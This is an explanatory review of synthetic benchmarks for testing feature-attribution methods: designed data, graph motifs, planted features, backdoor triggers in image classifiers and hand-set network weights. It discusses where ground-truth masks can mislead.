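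## If the data are designed, does the network use what the designer intended?

Human markings don't show whether the network relied on the marked features. Researchers can try to settle this by making the data themselves. They choose a rule that links some features to the label, generate examples from it, and train a network until it predicts the labels accurately. They then treat the features in the rule as the ground truth. This assumes that an accurate network has learned the rule, which the procedure doesn't check.

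### From a rule to an answer key

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, follows the recipe for tables of numbers. Each example has 20 features and belongs to one of three classes. In one task, each class has its own formula:

s₀ = sin(x₀) + x₁²

s₁ = x₂x₃ + x₄

s₂ = cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃²

Katakam adds random noise to the three results, and the class with the highest total becomes the label. Features x₅ to x₁₉ do not affect the label. The ground truth is input times gradient, calculated from the designer's formulas rather than the trained network.

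The network classified 85.1% of new examples correctly. Katakam scores attributions only on those examples, because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer. But it may have done the same to reach a right one. In training, the network matched the label of every example, including the labels that noise had changed. The formulas alone would not give the changed labels, so the network must have learned something besides the formulas. SHAP put 41% of its attribution on the fifteen irrelevant features, and LIME put 62% there. The benchmark counts all of this as error, although some of it may accurately describe the network.

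Removing the noise would not fully solve the problem. Adding 5x₇ to all three formulas does not change which is highest, so every label stays the same. A network could therefore learn the labels perfectly and still have raw class scores that depend on x₇.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a software library that also generates features from a chosen distribution and labels from a function y = h(x). But for one of its tests, the library computes the exact Shapley values of the trained network f and correlates each method's scores with them. These values are correct for f whether or not f resembles h.

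Calculating a Shapley value requires the network's average output given each possible subset of the features. With real data, testers have to estimate how the unknown features vary given the known ones, and many combinations are too rare to estimate well. Liu and colleagues chose the distribution, so they can calculate this variation instead of estimating it. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, which limits the test to tables with fairly few features.

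Computing Shapley values requires choosing how to fill in unknown features. Suppose f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the example being explained. If we fill in an unknown feature based on the known one, the expected output is 0.8 when only x₂ is known. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives x₁ a Shapley value of 0.6 and x₂ a value of 0.4, although f doesn't use x₂. If we fill in unknown features independently of the known ones, the values are 1 and 0. XAI-Bench offers both versions. Liu and colleagues recommend the independent one for explaining a model's decision, such as why it denied a loan.

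Exact Shapley values are a fair standard for methods that try to approximate them, and Liu and colleagues recommend the test for that purpose. A method that measures something else, such as the plain gradient, can score badly without being wrong. Calculating exact Shapley values for a photograph with thousands of pixels takes too much computation, so designers of image benchmarks go back to assuming that the network learned the intended rule.

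### What high accuracy can establish

A careful designer can at least rule out some shortcuts. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, draw one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty) on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds differ from the training ones. Four networks with different architectures reached about 99% accuracy on the test images.

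A network can't reach 99% accuracy without getting information from the shape, because neither the background nor the shape's position or colour carries information about the class. The accuracy doesn't show that what the network uses matches the whole ground-truth mask, though Domeniconi and colleagues "reasonably assume" that it does. As Zhang and colleagues point out in *AttributionLab*, a network might recognise a square by the entire square, by its straight lines or by its corners alone.

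The difference matters because of how Domeniconi and colleagues score the maps. They use cosine similarity:

similarity = Σaᵢgᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σgᵢ²)

Suppose a network relies only on the shape's corners, which make up a quarter of the mask, and a faithful map highlights only those pixels, all equally. The map's similarity to the mask is √(1/4) = 0.5. A map that equally highlights the whole shape and three times as much background also gets 0.5. Clark and colleagues use the share of attribution inside the mask, because a network may need only part of the mask. That share would be 1.00 for the first map and 0.25 for the second.

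Even attribution outside the shape isn't always wrong, although Domeniconi and colleagues call highlighting the background "definitely an error" because the background doesn't predict the class. Filling an empty circle with the colour of its outline turns it into a filled circle, which is a different class. An accurate network therefore has to respond to the pixels inside an empty circle, even though they show only background. The background elsewhere could also matter if it helps the network cancel noise, as a suppressor variable does.

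Domeniconi and colleagues built the dataset mainly to judge removal tests and other measures that need no ground truth. They check how well each measure correlates with the cosine similarity, so a mistaken mask would distort those results too. Average Drop, a common measure that hides the parts of an image a map doesn't highlight, had the lowest correlation. It also had the lowest correlation on a dataset of artificial birds whose scores come partly from removing body parts, which supports this finding.

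### An accurate network that missed half the evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption directly with a training set of just two images, one per class. The first has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A designer would mark both objects in each image as relevant, since either the central objects or the ones near the edge are enough to tell the classes apart.

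The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two versions, one with only the centre object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge versions correctly but got only one of the two centre versions right, the result expected from guessing.

Their conclusion that the network completely ignored the centre is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the centre object could change the network's output without switching the class. The network had also never seen images with a missing object. It was trained on only two images, and a larger dataset in which the edge object was sometimes absent would have forced it to learn about the centre. But the example is still enough to show that a network can reach 100% accuracy while relying on only part of the designed evidence. An attribution that highlighted only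 the edge object would describe this network well, but it would score worse against the designer's mask because it missed the centre.

Many models of the same type can be equally accurate while using different information. Zhang and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, a name they take from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 work. Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, so x₁ = x₂ in every example, and the label is that reading. The four functions below all predict the label perfectly. The scores are input times gradient, computed at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

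| Function | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 | −2 |

A designer who computed the labels from x₁ would accept only the first row, but each row is correct for its own function. More data of the same kind would not help, because the functions differ only on inputs where the thermometers disagree.

### No single ranking can fit every network

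Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about collinear features, meaning features that correlate with one another. The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many examples. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts one of any two features above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

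The theorem says that no ranking can have all three properties, given one assumption: for any two features in a collinear group, there is a model f in which j is more important and another model f′ in which k is. The proof takes a few lines:

1. A complete ranking must put either j above k or k above j. Suppose it puts j above k.
2. A stable ranking is the same for every model, so it also puts j above k for f′.
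3. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking must put k above j, which is a contradiction.
4. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument applied to f gives a contradiction.

The conclusion depends on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues defend with a symmetry argument. Suppose features j and k are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them doesn't change how well a model can do. If their importance differs in an accurate model, swapping that model's two inputs produces an equally accurate model in which their importance is swapped. The argument fails if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training procedure favours particular features.

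The effect also appears in practice. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. In a breast cancer dataset, retraining with a different random seed reversed the order of some correlated features about 48% of the time. Their remedy is to give up completeness by averaging the importance scores over many models, such as 25, so that interchangeable features tie. But the average describes what models of this type tend to learn, so it can't explain why one particular network made a decision.

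A designer's mask is the same for every network trained on the data. If two features are interchangeable and the mask marks only one, it must be wrong for some equally accurate network, such as one that uses only the other feature. Marking both avoids choosing between them, but the mask is then inaccurate for a network that uses only one.

Designers can often avoid making features exactly interchangeable. If the label depends on x₁, and x₂ is only a noisy copy of it, a network that relies on x₂ will be less accurate, so high accuracy is some evidence that the network uses x₁. Making the features independent removes the problem. Designers can do this for columns in a table, but not for the corners and sides of a square, which always appear together.

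### The house that needs only a roof

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from graph neural networks. The paper that introduced GNNExplainer also proposed a set of synthetic tests, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). The tests use random graphs with small planted patterns, called motifs, that determine the class. An explanation scores well if it finds the motif. A common motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top, which has five nodes and six edges.

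Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several ways such comparisons go wrong. One is redundant evidence, where the mask marks more than a network needs. For example, if triangles occur nowhere else in the graphs, a network can recognise a house by its roof alone, so it needs only three of the five nodes in the mask. A faithful explanation that gives those three nodes a score of 1 and all others 0 then loses marks through no fault of its own. Its IoU is 3/5 = 0.60, and its AUROC is 0.80 because the two remaining nodes of the house tie with every node outside it.

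A network may also need no evidence for one of the classes. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a graph network built from decision trees, so that people can read the rule it has learned. To tell graphs containing a house from graphs containing a cycle, the network learned to count the nodes it recognised as part of a house. It answered "house" if there were at least five and "cycle" otherwise. It never learned what a cycle is, so no node in the cycle is evidence for "cycle". The benchmark's mask still marks the cycle, so an explanation that correctly highlighted nothing there would fail.

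Some answers are too easy to recover. Every node in a house is within two steps of every other, so if the task is to explain the label of a node in a house, an explanation that lists the node's nearest neighbours will include much of the mask without using any information about the network. Faber and colleagues also warn that weak networks, which predict the labels poorly, may have learned a quite different rule. High accuracy guards against this last problem but not the others, because a network can classify graphs correctly while recognising houses by their roofs or never learning what a cycle is.

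### Counting edges instead of finding houses

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a shortcut in whole datasets. In one benchmark, each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. The house has the same five edges as the cycle plus one across the middle, so graphs with a house have slightly more edges. The average number of edges per node is always 2.08 with a house and 2 with a cycle. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from this average without recognising either shape. The same shortcut works for three of the four benchmarks they examined.

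They trained three kinds of graph network, all of which reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. Then they scored explanations against two answer keys, the original motif and a new key that marks the nodes with more than three edges. They used integrated gradients and CAM, a method that divides the output into contributions from individual nodes. These are the average AUROCs for the house-and-cycle benchmark:

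| Network | Integrated gradients, motif key | Integrated gradients, edge-count key | CAM, motif key | CAM, edge-count key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

GESN passes messages between nodes using fixed random weights, while GIN and GC learn theirs. Changing the key lowers the score of integrated gradients on GIN from perfect to worse than chance, but raises its score on GESN from 0.776 to perfect. A tester with only the motif key would have concluded that both methods work poorly on GESN.

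Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the edge count, while GIN and GC learned the intended rule. The results for GESN and GIN fit this well, but GC's do not, since both methods agree better with the edge-count key. It is also somewhat circular to use attributions to find out what a network learned and then use the result to question tests of attributions. The shortcut's existence doesn't depend on any of this, because anyone can confirm it by counting edges.

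The opposite error can also occur, when an explanation matches the designer's answer but not what the network uses. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset in which each motif can be made to occur more often with a particular type of surrounding graph. A network trained on the biased version can learn to rely on the surroundings. When Zhao and colleagues applied the explanation method PGExplainer to such a network, it highlighted the motif much as it had for a network trained on unbiased data. PGExplainer would look good if scored against the motif, although it had failed to reveal the bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the exact ground truth for the biased network is unknown, so the result suggests an error but can't measure its size.

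### Can a better generator fix it?

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, designed a data generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid these pitfalls. It grows many small random graphs, each around one motif, and connects them into a large graph. The network has to predict a label for each node:

label = (number of motifs that include at least one of the node's neighbours) − 1

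In the basic version, every node has one or two such motifs, so the network has to distinguish one from two, not just detect a motif. Each node also has eleven numerical features, four of which correlate with the label. The generator produces separate masks for nodes, edges and numerical features.

Agarwal and colleagues handle redundant evidence by allowing several correct answers. They compare an explanation with each valid mask and keep the highest IoU. In their chemistry example, either of two chemical groups attached to a carbon ring can explain why a molecule causes mutations, so an explanation that finds either one gets full credit.

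ShapeGGen's design does not rule out several of the known pitfalls, although Agarwal and colleagues write that its ground truth is not prone to them. The basic version still uses the house and marks all of it, so a network that recognises houses by their triangles needs only part of the mask. With only two labels, a network can learn to detect a second motif and assign the other label by default, as the readable network did with cycles. Four numerical features also correlate with the label, so a network can get at least part of the answer from them without using the motifs.

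The node mask also includes more nodes than the rule uses. Agarwal and colleagues define it to mark the nodes of every motif within the network's reach, which is three steps in the basic version, but the label depends only on motifs that include an immediate neighbour. So even a network that had learned the rule exactly might not rely on every node in the mask.

Accepting several answers helps only if the designer knows them all, and the edge-count shortcut shows how easily one can be missed. It also makes the test too lenient. If the designer accepts either the triangle or the square, and a network relies only on the triangle, an explanation that highlights the square still gets a perfect score. To mark it wrong, the tester would have to know which shape the network uses.

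ShapeGGen makes some failures less likely and lets researchers vary one property of the data at a time. For example, Agarwal and colleagues could compare the same explanation methods on triangles and on houses. But a generator controls only the data, and training can still produce any network that fits the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore avoid training and write the network's weights by hand.

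## Can a network be made to rely on a known feature?

One way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. Another is to train it on data whose labels can't be predicted well without one particular feature. The experimenter plants that feature in the inputs, makes sure nothing else in them helps predict the label, and trains the network until it is accurate. The experimenter then changes only the planted feature to check whether the output follows it.

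### Closing off the other routes to the label

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts with a network that detects cancer in X-rays. Some of its training images come from a general hospital, and others from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner. Most cancer cases carry the timestamp, so the network may learn to rely on it. But it may instead learn to recognise tumours and ignore the timestamp, in which case an attribution map that leaves the corner blank is correct. Planting a feature that correlates with the label therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on it.

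In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built a benchmark from images of dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal. They found that a network did well on the background alone, and marked only the background as relevant. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone but also on the animal alone, so doing well on the background alone did not show that the background was the only relevant feature.

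Their remedy is to spoil the original labels first. With two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Alter part of the image according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image and leaving the negative ones alone.
3. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on new images made the same way.

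After the first step, the expected accuracy of a network that ignores the alteration is at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

because even a perfect recogniser of the original classes agrees with the new labels only with probability r. At r = 0.5 the new labels are coin tosses and p* is 0.5. Any network that does reliably better must be getting information from the alteration. Luck is not a serious worry, since the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 such labels is below 1 in 10⁴³.

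To reach 95% accuracy, the network must use the alteration on at least 90% of the images. It is right half the time on images where it ignores the alteration, so using the alteration on 90% of them gives an accuracy of at most 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The ground-truth mask covers every place an alteration could change, whichever class the image belongs to, because a network can also use the absence of an alteration as evidence. Clark and colleagues marked both corners in their T-and-L task for the same reason.

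### Birds with planted artefacts

Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to photographs of easily confused bird species. They trained 100 convolutional networks with r = 0.5, each on one pair of species and one of five alterations: blurred margins, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on new images. They measured the share of attribution inside the mask and expected it to be close to 1 whatever the mask's size.

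They tested the gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. None consistently came close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the mask covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a constant map would have scored.

The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when its absence was the evidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detected watermarks and output "negative" by default when there were none. Methods that perturb the image, such as LIME, are also at a disadvantage when the evidence is an absence, because they can easily hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one.

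As a network becomes more accurate during training, it has to rely more on the alteration, so the share of attribution inside the mask should rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP's share on watermarks also grew as the watermark became more visible, so it was lower for artefacts that are hard to see, where users need the most help.

A share near 1 is a strict demand, though. High accuracy shows that the planted feature decides the label, but other features may still move the score. Suppose a network computes

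score = 3w + 2x

and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. Let w be 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and let x lie between −1 and 1 depending on the bird's plumage. The sign of the score always matches w, so the network is 100% accurate. At w = x = 1, input times gradient gives the watermark 3 and the plumage 2. The watermark's share is only 60%, yet both scores are correct.

Zhou and colleagues accept that a prediction can depend on uninformative features, but argue that a method for finding what contributes to a network's performance should not highlight those features. However, the gradient and Grad-CAM explain the score for one image, not performance over a dataset, so part of the missing 31% may accurately describe the networks.

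When r is above 0.5, the birds themselves carry some information, and a network may use both them and the planted feature. To set a lower limit on the planted feature's share of the credit, Zhou and colleagues treat the altered region and the rest of the image as two players and accuracy as the payoff. If r = 0.8 and the network is perfectly accurate, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the altered region and at most 0.8 with only the rest. The altered region raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least 0.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is at least 0.35. Both players together raise accuracy by 0.5, so the altered region should get at least 0.35/0.5 = 70% of the credit. In general, the limit is 1.5 − r.

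When the planted feature was a watermark, the share of attribution SHAP gave it fell as r rose, which did not happen with the other alterations. The fall is awkward for a method that approximates Shapley values, although the payoff in the calculation is accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up the score for one image.

### Planted words

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so only the articles predicted the label, not the reviewer's opinion of the beer. They trained a recurrent network that reads each review word by word in both directions, and it reached over 97% accuracy. They used its attention weights as attributions.

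In two more versions, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were chosen at random. The table shows how attention was divided, averaged over eleven training runs.

| Location of the useful articles | Useful articles | Useless articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% | none | 89.7% |
| First half | 15.9% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| Second half | 12.0% | 12.6% | 75.4% |

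Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so in the first version they got little more attention than they would have if it were spread evenly. Attention also varied widely between runs. With the useful articles in the first half, one network put almost all its attention on them, but this did not happen again after retraining. The standard deviation across runs was 25.7 percentage points, larger than the average.

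The network must have used the articles despite giving them little attention, since it couldn't have reached 97% without them. It combines each word with its neighbours before computing attention, so the representation of "beer" may contain the information that "the" came before it, and attention on "beer" can then pass that information on. This would make attention weights a poor guide to which words the network uses, even when it relies entirely on the planted ones.

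Two-part systems like those in ERASER, here selecting single words, did much better. When all articles were useful, all but one system selected them almost perfectly. The exception tended to pick the first few words of the review, which still included some articles. When half the articles were useless, the systems selected almost nothing but articles, but one type often included useless ones and missed useful ones. Its predictions depended only on the words it selected, yet a reader could not have told which of those words mattered.

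### Comparing two networks on the same picture

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoid having to decide how large a score should be. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each combination. Each picture has two labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom". They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked both by removing one part of the picture at a time:

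| Network | Full picture | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues object that a network may fail on pictures with a part removed because they are unlike the training data. The main comparison still holds, because every object appears equally often in every scene. The scene therefore carries no information about the object, and no network could name 91.1% of the objects without using the objects themselves.

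The dog in a bedroom should therefore receive more attribution in the first network than in the second. Yang and Kim scale each map to lie between 0 and 1 and compute

contrast = average score on the object in the object network − average score on the object in the scene network

A map of zeros has a contrast of zero in this test, though it would pass a test that required only low scores on irrelevant objects. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the feature-attribution methods. The maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, changed little between networks and still outlined the dog.

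In a finer test, they pasted dogs into all the pictures of one scene class, then two, up to ten. A dog that appears in only one class identifies that class, while a dog that appears in all ten doesn't help tell them apart. To check this, they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests. Accuracy on that class fell from 97% to 78% if only bamboo forests had contained dogs in training, and from 95% to 93% if every class had. The loss dropped sharply between six and seven classes, from 14 to 21 points for up to six classes to at most 2 points for seven or more. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this pattern more closely than those of the other feature-attribution methods.

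Two further measures test for false positives in a single network. The first is whether a region of the scene gets a lower score once a dog covers it, since the dog doesn't help the network classify the scene. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's outputs. A method passes if the region's average score changes by less than 10% when this dog is added. In over 80% of pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the region a much higher score after the dog was added.

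This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. If f = x₁ − x₂, adding 5 to both features leaves the output unchanged, but input times gradient correctly adds 5 to the first score and subtracts 5 from the second. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores, so the region's average rises and input times gradient fails the test. The plain gradient doesn't change, so it passes. A search for pixels that leave the output unchanged may well find ones whose effects cancel like this.

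The gradient did well on both these measures but had low contrast between networks. Yang and Kim therefore advise choosing a method by the measure that matters for the application.

### A letter and two boxes

In these tests the answer depends on one region. Kim and colleagues, whose baseball-bat example showed how a shortcut can mislead a tester, also wanted networks that combine several regions. Their benchmark, SMERF, replaces the bat, the glove and the hitter with a letter and two boxes. Each image is a 64-by-64-pixel black square with up to three white objects at random positions: the letter A or B, a large 10-by-10-pixel box, and a small 4-by-4-pixel box.

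The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues call these buckets. They chose a rule, labelled every bucket by it, and trained a small convolutional network on thousands of images from each bucket. They did this for seven rules:

| Objects involved | The answer is 1 if | Buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | the large box is present | 12 |
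| Letter | the letter is B | 8 |
| Both boxes | both boxes are present | 12 |
| All three | with a small box, the large box is present; without it, the letter is B | 10 |
| All three | with a large box, the small box is present; without it, the letter is B | 10 |
| All three | with a small box, the letter is B; without it, the large box is present | 10 |
| All three | with a large box, the letter is B; without it, the small box is present | 10 |

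Some rules use fewer than twelve buckets because they give no answer when they need a letter and there is none.

The buckets make it possible to check the rule one object at a time. Under the two-box rule, for example, a network that relied only on the large box would get every image with just a large box wrong. Kim and colleagues tested each network on 400 or 500 unseen images per bucket. Accuracy in every bucket was 100% for the first two rules and at least 90% for the others. This is much better evidence than a single accuracy figure, which can be high even if the network always fails in one bucket.

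They scored the attributions by IoU and by the shares of attribution that fell on the relevant and irrelevant objects. To compute IoU, they blurred each map and kept as many of its top pixels as the relevant objects contain. They counted an average above 0.5 as a pass for both IoU and the share on relevant objects.

Unlike IoU, the share also registers attribution on an irrelevant object that scores only slightly below the relevant one.

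The ten methods performed as follows on average:

| Method | Share above 0.5, one object matters | Share, several objects matter | IoU above 0.5, several objects matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | no | still low | no |
| Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT | yes | just above 0.5 | no |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | yes | larger drop | no |
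| Deep Taylor decomposition | yes | lower than with one object | no |

LRP, DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition pass the output score back through the network layer by layer and divide it among the inputs. DeconvNet also works backwards through the network, but it is closer to guided backpropagation.

Averages hide failures in particular buckets. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to put more than half its attribution on the relevant object in every bucket for both one-object rules. When several objects mattered, the only method to do this was one version of LRP, and only for the two-box rule. Most methods put more attribution on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones in most buckets.

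Adding objects to an image lowered the scores even when the network did not use them. A letter took some of the attribution away from the large box, although the rule depended only on the box. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule a network followed.

Two larger convolutional networks gave similar results. Training networks to resist small malicious changes to the image helped the gradient and SmoothGrad when one object mattered, but scores still dropped when several did. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered the scores further. Every method then scored far below 0.5 in the worst buckets, even for the simple rules.

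The black background may have favored some methods. Black pixels have the value zero, so input times gradient always gives them zero attribution, however the network uses them, as does integrated gradients with a black baseline. The plain gradient can put attribution on the background, which lowers its share. Some of the gap between the first two rows of the table could come from this difference rather than from a more accurate explanation of the network.

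The masks for the complex rules are also open to dispute. Under the first rule that involves all three objects, an image with a letter A and a small box but no large box has the answer 0. The mask marks the small box because the rule checks it first. But removing the small box would leave the answer at 0, because the answer would then depend on the letter, and an A also gives 0. Removing the letter instead would also leave it at 0, and only adding a large box would change it. A method that measures the effect of removing one object at a time could therefore correctly give the small box no importance and be marked wrong.

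The bucket test verifies that an irrelevant letter doesn't change the label, but the letter could still shift the score, like the plumage in 3w + 2x. Some attribution to the letter would then be accurate. Comparing the network's raw scores on pairs of images that differ only in the letter would settle how much attribution is accurate.

### Patches that switch the label

Another kind of planted feature comes from security research. A network with a backdoor classifies ordinary images normally but gives an attacker's chosen label to any image that contains a certain patch, called a trigger. The same photograph gets its usual label without the patch, so the patch causes the change.

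Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, built 36 such networks from three convolutional designs, with triggers that varied in size, position and appearance. They drew a box around the strongest part of each saliency map and compared it with the trigger's box. They also replaced everything inside the drawn box with pixels from the original photograph and counted how often the network returned to the correct label, which they call the recovery rate. These are the averages over six combinations of size and position for one of the designs, VGG-16:

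| Method | IoU | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Feature ablation | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, and feature ablation removes pixels in groups. Lin and colleagues conclude that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the whole trigger.

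Small changes in the set-up changed the results so much that a ranking of methods from one network and one trigger would be of little use. With the largest trigger on VGG-16, the gradient's recovery rate was 24% when the trigger was always in a corner and 84% when its position was random, while occlusion's rate fell from 45% to 9%. For the two smaller corner triggers, Grad-CAM's recovery rates were 63% and 13% on VGG-16 but 100% for both on another network, ResNet-50.

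A method can also get a high recovery rate by drawing boxes that are too large, since a box around the whole image restores the whole photograph. Grad-CAM had a perfect recovery rate for the smallest corner trigger on ResNet-50, but an IoU of only 0.16. If its boxes contained the entire trigger, they typically covered about six times the trigger's area.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) set out four requirements for a benchmark of attribution methods. It should leave the network unchanged, keep its inputs similar to the training data, provide an answer that testers can verify, and use a measure that responds when the attribution changes. They rate earlier benchmarks between 2 and 3 out of 4 and their own, BackX, at 3.5. They object that the design of Lin and colleagues does not guarantee that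 the trigger alone causes the changed prediction.

BackX takes an image with a trigger and restores pixels from the clean version, following the attribution map. This disturbs the image less than replacing pixels with black or grey, since the new pixels come from the same photograph. But a half-restored trigger may still be unlike anything the network saw in training, so BackX only partly meets the second requirement. Yang and colleagues also point out that the attribution can change depending on which output is explained and how the map is processed after it is calculated. A tester has to settle both before comparing methods.

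### Which pixels, and which features in practice

A trigger shows that a region matters but not which of its pixels do. Lin and colleagues show a case where restoring part of the trigger was enough to bring back the correct label. The watermark in the bird photographs had three fixed letters followed by four random digits, at a random place inside a larger rectangle. A network could recognise it from the letters alone, which is again a reason to prefer the share to IoU. To find out which pixels the network needs, a tester would have to alter the watermark piece by piece, again risking images unlike the training data.

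The method also works only for features confined to part of the input. Zhou and colleagues require this of each alteration because if the mask covered the whole image, every map would have a share of 1. A natural shortcut, however, can cover the whole image. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter images, for instance, the evidence is in every pixel, and there is no region where an attribution would be wrong.

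Planted features are also unusually strong. In most of these tests a single feature completely determines the label, whereas a network trained on ordinary data can combine many weak clues. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, and Kim and colleagues treat their scores as a rough upper limit. The stadium backgrounds support both claims. But planted tests are not easier in every way. In the bird experiments, the evidence for half the images was the absence of an alteration. Such evidence may be rarer in practice, and perturbation methods are badly suited to showing it.

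There is little reason to expect any of these scores to carry over to current language models, which are transformers. Zhou and colleagues, Yang and Kim, Kim and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues used convolutional or recurrent networks, and Grad-CAM's recovery rates changed drastically even between two convolutional designs. The procedure for planting a feature does carry over, because the limit on accuracy without that feature depends on the data, not the network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a network, developers train another that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method finds it.

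## Can a network's weights be written so that the answer is known?

A trained network could be following any of many equally accurate rules, and training does not show which. A designer who chooses the rule first and then sets the weights by hand to implement it knows what the network uses. The function f = 3a − 2b + 0c is a tiny network of this kind, and its zero weight on c means that it ignores c. The hard part is building a larger network that people still understand completely and that attribution software can treat like any other.

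Zhang and colleagues wrote such weights for an image classifier that names the colour covering the most pixels. Each image has a dark grey background, with red, green and blue values each 20 out of 255, and four patches shaped like triangles, squares or circles. Each patch has its own colour, but about half its pixels, chosen at random, keep the background colour. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and compares the counts.

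### Counting colours with ReLU units

The network consists mostly of ReLU units, the standard building block of image classifiers. ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them can tell whether a whole number x is greater than i:

above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For x = 7 and i = 4 this gives 3 − 2 = 1, and for x = 4 it gives 0. Two of these detectors together pick out a single number N:

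equals(x, N) = ReLU(above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N))

With N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has the colour (R, G, B) if all three of its values match:

match = ReLU(equals(r, R) + equals(g, G) + equals(b, B) − 2)

Three matches give 1, while two or fewer give 0.

The next layers count the matches. The simplest version uses filters whose weights are all 1 and moves each filter by its own width, so every pixel enters exactly one sum. On a 6-by-6 grid, a 3-by-3 filter produces four partial sums, which a 2-by-2 filter adds up. Trained networks don't have such regular weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with irregular ones. For example, one filter might give a pixel a weight of 0.3 and another a weight of 0.7. The next layer adds the two results, so the pixel still counts once. A final softmax turns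 the counts into probabilities.

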